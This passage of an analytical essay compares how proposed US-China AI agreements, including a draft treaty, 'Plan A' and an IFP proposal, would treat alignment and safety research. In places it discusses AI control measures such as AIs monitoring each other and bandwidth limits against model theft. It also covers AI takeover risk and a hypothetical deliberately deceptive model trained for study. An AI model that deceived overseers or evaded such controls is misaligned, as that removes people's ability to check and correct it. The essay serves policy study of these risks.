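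| Infrastructure, such as shared testing software or a joint computing cluster | Each side can more easily see what the other does on a shared system | Researchers could use the same tools and chips for capabilities research |
| Evaluations, such as tests of what a model can do | Tests measure a model without directly improving it | Tests of hacking ability could expose secrets, and techniques for getting the best performance out of a model could improve it |

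Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations, though they would not rule out sharing either of those. Some evaluations are fairly harmless, such as tests of whether a model produces false or biased content. Others are riskier because they can involve techniques that improve a model's answers. Asking a model to "think step by step" began as one such simple technique, and developers later built it into some of their products. To guard against planted flaws in verification tools, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find mistakes.

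The Cold War provides a good precedent for sharing a safety technology with an enemy. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries benefited from fewer accidents, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A method for detecting deception in a model might be similar if a developer could describe it without describing how it trained the model. Human feedback and step grading would not have met that condition, because these safety methods were themselves training methods.

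Alignment research, the most important part of a safety exemption, is not one of the four areas. The work that rivals can most easily share mainly helps them check on each other. Better verification would still help a rival tell honest safety projects from ones used as cover. Both countries could start on it before they agreed about anything else, and without revealing how they train their models. Wagman (2026) similarly argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a wider agreement could rest on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes instead of trust.

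### A written or a tacit exemption

Even if both governments wanted to spare safety research, they would still have to decide whether to write the exemption down. That decision depends partly on how clear a red line should be, which is disputed.

Hendrycks and Khoja defend some ambiguity. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be. No rival has tested that threshold by taking down the American power grid. Courts also apply vague terms such as "reasonable" without much trouble, while tax law, which relies on precise rules, is particularly fragile. Talks and the milder steps of the escalation ladder can clear up any remaining misunderstanding.

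Barnett and Scher think deterrence requires clear red lines. They say a red line should be an activity that others can monitor, that corresponds to something a state wants to prevent, and that the state has plainly communicated. Their example is training a model that reaches a certain level of hacking ability. They are unsure whether a system of mutual sabotage would be stable, and say agreements supporting it could be formal or informal.

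The examples of successful ambiguity involve acts that the other side can easily avoid. A country loses nothing by staying well away from the American power grid. Safety researchers, however, often need to work near the red line, because the models and methods there are the ones they most need to understand. If the line is unclear, careful developers will cancel useful experiments, while reckless developers will go ahead. A prohibition can therefore stay somewhat vague, but a safety exemption has to be clear enough for researchers to rely on.

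A better argument against a precise exemption comes from tax law. A company that knows exactly which projects count as safety research can design a capabilities project to fit the definition. The risk is greater when the definition depends on a project's purpose than when it limits chips or model age, because a company cannot satisfy a chip limit by rewriting its research plan.

A written exemption also creates a diplomatic problem. A promise not to sabotage safety research implies that the government might sabotage other research, and few governments would want to sign such a promise. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a way around this in its account of the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. Each government already favored the restraint for its own reasons, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it. The two governments could similarly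 declare that testing and inspecting existing models is in everyone's interest, without mentioning sabotage.

Such declarations would be easy to make because they would change very little. A government is already unlikely to attack a team that only tests old models. CFR's article rightly warns that the 2024 agreement is a poor template for anything that would constrain China's AI development. Alignment work that involves further training needs protection more, but a rival also has more reason to refuse it.

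The most workable arrangement is probably partly written and partly tacit. Public declarations could cover running and inspecting existing models. For further training, the governments could agree on a written compute limit and a right to inspect, so that researchers below the limit would know they were safe. They could judge larger projects case by case, which would preserve some of the ambiguity that Hendrycks and Khoja value and give companies less of a definition to exploit. Barnett and Scher also raise the possibility of emergency communication channels between rivals. Large safety projects would need one so that a government with doubts about a training run could ask what it was for before deciding whether to stop it.

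## How proposed agreements treat safety research

None of the most detailed proposals for slowing AI gives safety research a general exemption. Each sets restrictions, such as limits on large training runs or on the capability of new models, and safety researchers may do whatever those restrictions allow.

### What the strictest draft leaves legal

Of the proposed agreements, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute leaves the least room for safety research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable, perhaps for decades, while people kept using existing models.

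Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the treaty harder to verify. This covers better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across small sites, and better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, is not restricted. The article does not mention alignment, interpretability or safety testing, so the general rules determine their status.

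| Safety work | Status under the draft |
|---|---|
| Theory, testing an existing model, or reading its internals | Legal, by inference, because none of this trains a model |
| Training that uses up to 10^22 operations | Legal without a report or approval |
| Further training of an existing model with 10^22 to 10^23 operations, or training a new model with 10^22 to 10^24 | Legal if American and Chinese inspectors both approve in writing and the developer uses only techniques on an approved list |
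| Training above those limits | Banned, though officials may make exceptions for activities such as "safety evaluations" |
| Developing a training method that would make general-purpose AI much more capable | Restricted at any size and for any purpose |

The draft has separate tests for the size of a training run and for what the research might lead to. InstructGPT's small training run would have passed the size test, but officials could still have restricted research on training with human feedback because it is a better way to train general-purpose AI. They would also have decided whether to ban the research or allow it under monitoring.

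Alignment researchers could try a new remedy in small runs, but officials would have to add it to the approved list before it could be used in a larger one. The head of the treaty's technical body could also immediately change which research is restricted if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the American and Chinese governments both agreed to keep it.

The treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, even if they call the work safety research. American and Chinese auditors could also work inside organisations whose projects are hard to tell from restricted research, and this would probably cover most alignment teams at frontier companies. But a surprise inspection needs the consent of both governments, so either could block one at its own laboratories.

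The draft also makes AI deterrence a legal right. If there is credible evidence of a violation, a member may sabotage or bomb the project as a last resort, and the other members agree not to retaliate. A laboratory that stays within the rules has something close to a written safety exemption from such attacks, whatever the purpose of its work.

The rules on automated research are the most out of date. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that it was not obvious that running existing models could advance AI much. They warned that once AI could do a substantial part of AI development, a treaty would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. The 2026 experiments with automated researchers suggest that this point is near or has already passed, and the draft treaty contains few controls on use.

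### The case against an exemption

Scher and colleagues want alignment research to continue. They propose a long halt to frontier development partly so that this research can catch up, and suggest that the halt might end only after the field has had years of success in solving alignment problems. But they oppose continuing frontier development for the sake of alignment.

They argue that research makes any limit on compute less effective over time, citing an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, after a little over four years a training run too small to require reporting would produce a model as good as the largest the treaty allowed at the start. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone saved about two years' worth of computation. An exemption for any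 training method that someone called safety research could allow such a discovery.

Scher and colleagues also reject the idea that a short pause would be enough because AI could do the alignment research. The first AI systems able to help might not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous. Developers would need to align these systems first, or get useful work out of systems they could not trust. They think neither is likely to work, and call relying on AI to do the research "an irresponsible gamble".

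This is a strong case against exempting new frontier models and new training methods, but a much weaker one against testing existing models, which the draft allows anyway. It also depends on governments being able to stop people from developing and sharing ideas. The draft estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough to monitor, but says that a small group working on a different approach to AI would be much harder to find.

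### Plan A and its rising ceiling

Plan A would let frontier models keep improving, but more slowly. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the two countries set a ceiling on the capability of new models and raise it together from the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at roughly the level of the best human experts, and large numbers of these AIs then work on alignment.

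A ceiling on capability addresses what people fear more directly than a limit on computation does. But Scher and colleagues chose to limit computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. To enforce Plan A's ceiling, regulators would presumably have to test models during training and stop any that approached it.

Alexander gives several reasons for not simply stopping. Arms control agreements often collapse, so the world should use the time before this one does. The two countries might fail to find about 1.5 percent of existing chips, and a secret project using them could become dangerous after a decade or more. Better chips and algorithms might eventually let a university train dangerous AI, which no agreement could control. Finally, a long delay leaves people exposed to nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers that advanced AI might reduce.

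Because every company may build up to the ceiling, safety researchers would keep getting stronger models to study without an exemption, but their own research could still be restricted. According to *AI 2040 transparency plan*, regulators would have to decide which research improves safety enough to justify its effect on capability. They might have to judge a new model design that learns from less data but is also easier to interpret, or research on ways to supervise stronger AI. Each country would regulate its own companies, and everyone else could check what they were doing.

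Plan A deals with capability spillover mostly by sharing it. Nearly all frontier research would be public, so a company that found a better training method while studying safety could not keep it as an advantage. Plan A very roughly estimates that two thirds of new algorithms would leak to secret projects under this system, compared with about 14 percent if researchers and auditors had to stay inside sealed data centres. It would reduce the danger by discouraging the development of new algorithms.

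Openness would also make cheating harder to hide. If a country cheated anyway, its rival could destroy the computers built since the deal, because they would either have a remote switch or be located in a third country.

### The case for broad protection

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, makes the best argument for exempting more than tests on existing models. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says that human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade to solve alignment. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking at 100 times human speed, could do it in a few years. If he is right and an agreement lasts only a decade or so, a ban on both stronger models and automated research could mean that the agreement ends before alignment is solved.

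A related argument is that a pause allows more safety research if it comes later. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises advice for a careful company that is one to 12 months ahead of its competitors. The company should usually keep improving its models until they can automate safety research, and only then use its lead to pause. If AI makes safety research three times as fast, a six-month pause allows as much work as 18 months at the old pace. But according to the roadmap, this plan might well end in an AI takeover, and a company with a much larger lead could pause earlier. The argument for waiting is therefore weaker for a treaty that could last ten years.

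The disagreement with Scher and colleagues is largely about whether people can safely get work out of expert-level AI before they have aligned it. Plan A relies on guarded data centres, with AIs from different companies watching one another. Each research centre could send out only about one megabyte per second. At that rate, stealing a ten-terabyte model would take about four months using the whole connection, and more than 30 years if the transfer had to be hidden in a hundredth of the traffic. This limit would make the model much harder to steal, but it would not stop the AI from doing dishonest research.

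Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if governments adopt Plan A. That is 50,000 times the risk that Compton accepted for the first nuclear test. He defends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse. He and his coauthors give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

### Whether Plan A's checks depend on human judgement

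One critic of Plan A argues that all its checks end with someone interpreting the evidence. An inspector who finds unexplained computing has to judge whether it is an accounting error or part of a secret project. A regulator has to judge whether a company's argument that its model is safe is sound or merely convenient. The critic adds that in the failures Plan A describes, the monitoring mostly works, but regulators defer to companies and leaders approve what they already wanted to do.

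*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also criticizes the influence of powerful countries. In the scenario, countries end up banning a training practice when most of them consider it unsafe, with more weight given to those with more bargaining power. A powerful country could therefore get a useful safety method banned, or protect a dangerous method that its companies wanted.

*AI 2040 transparency plan* comes closest to a reply. It also treats bad regulation as a greater concern than secret projects, and gives this as its main reason for making research public despite the leaks. If only officials and the companies can see the evidence, the officials must rely on experts who have a stake in the decision. Publishing it lets academics, competitors and courts challenge a bad judgement.

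Openness answers part of the criticism by making it harder for a regulator to hide a bad decision. But outside experts may disagree, and a government in a crisis may not wait for them. The threat of losing its computers gives a country a reason not to cheat, but it does not help an honest official interpret an ambiguous experiment.

The other designs also rely on judgement, but disagreement has different effects in each. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, a large permitted run cannot start if either inspector refuses. Under Plan A, a country could apparently let its own company continue research that other countries objected to until they persuaded or pressured it to stop. The draft is more likely than Plan A to delay useful safety research, but less likely to allow dangerous research.

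### Moving resources into safety research

IFP's proposal treats safety research most generously. It would leave AI development alone until automated research crossed a threshold for severe risk. The government would then encourage companies to move chips and staff to getting existing AI into wider use and to making further automation safer, either by improving the models or by preparing society for their effects.

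Under this policy, resources can go to safety research, and researchers may study any model. IFP expects that AI might even improve much faster than it does today. However, IFP leaves open which activities would count as risky and whether the government should influence where the resources go.

The proposal also gives little detail on how to distinguish safety research from the work it is meant to replace. A company that crossed the threshold would have a reason to relabel that work as safety research, and automated alignment research is itself automated AI research. IFP recommends more transparency from companies and a programme to develop verification tools, which could eventually help.

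A rival would find the plan less attractive. It consists of recommendations to the American government and does not promise to protect anyone's research from sabotage. It suggests working with China on guidelines for rapid gains in capability, but also recommends tighter chip controls to extend the American lead. A rival would get little of the capability spillover and would still have to fear American dominance, both of which count against tolerance under the condition given earlier.

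### One project under every design

Suppose a laboratory wants to train its best unreleased model further to study when the model deceives people. The project has 5,000 chips, and AI systems run most of the experiments under human supervision. They also deliberately train one copy of the model to be deceptive, to see whether their tests can detect it.

The training itself may take little compute. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. The set of advice examples in *Teaching Claude Why* has three million tokens, so training a model with a trillion parameters on a set that size would take about 2 × 10^19 operations. That is roughly a five-hundredth of the level at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft requires approval. Most of the chips would be used to run the model and the AI researchers.

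A project that used all its chips for training would reach the limits quickly. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations. At the same efficiency, 5,000 chips would take about 34 minutes and would reach the 10^23 limit on further training in under six hours.

The table includes rules from earlier sections. None of the proposals discusses this exact project, so every verdict involves some inference.

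| Design | Could the project go ahead? | Terms | Main inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Perhaps | The rival decides whether the project looks like autonomous AI development | Human supervision would be enough to reassure the rival |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft | Yes, in small runs, if the model was legal to train | The chips are in a monitored site, and runs above 10^22 operations need approval from both countries | AI researchers may do the work, because the draft does not forbid it |
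| Larsen and Dean's limit on capabilities compute | Yes | Work that makes models more capable counts towards the limit | Studying deception would not count |
| Lifland and colleagues' age rule | Yes, with older AI researchers | The AI researchers finished training at least nine months ago | The model under study may be newer |
| Plan A | Yes, if the model stays below the ceiling | The work happens in a monitored research centre, and outsiders can see nearly all of it | Regulators would approve of the research |
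| IFP | Yes, and the government might encourage it | No fixed limit on chips or models | The project's own AI researchers would not count as risky automation |

Whether Plan A allows the project could change over time. The scenario includes about six months in 2029 when the two countries ban AI research that needs a lot of computing, and the project would presumably have to stop then. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, the answer depends mostly on whether the model predates the treaty. An older model could be of any size, but if the laboratory had trained a new one above the limit, it would already have broken the treaty.

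The proposals would also treat the deliberately deceptive copy differently. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander expects researchers to create misaligned AIs under strict controls and study them. Under the draft treaty, small runs would go unnoticed, but officials can pause any larger run that shows worrying behaviour. They would need to recognise that this project was producing the behaviour on purpose. An exception for "safety evaluations" might help, but the draft does not specify whether training a deceptive model counts as evaluating one.

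Suppose researchers find a remedy for deception that also makes models much better at planning. Under IFP's proposal, the company could probably keep the method private and use it in its next model. Under Plan A, the method would become public, and competitors could use it up to the ceiling. The draft treaty requires governments to set up secure ways to report and contain accidental discoveries of this kind. Officials might then keep the method secret to stop AI from becoming more capable, which would leave other laboratories without a working remedy.
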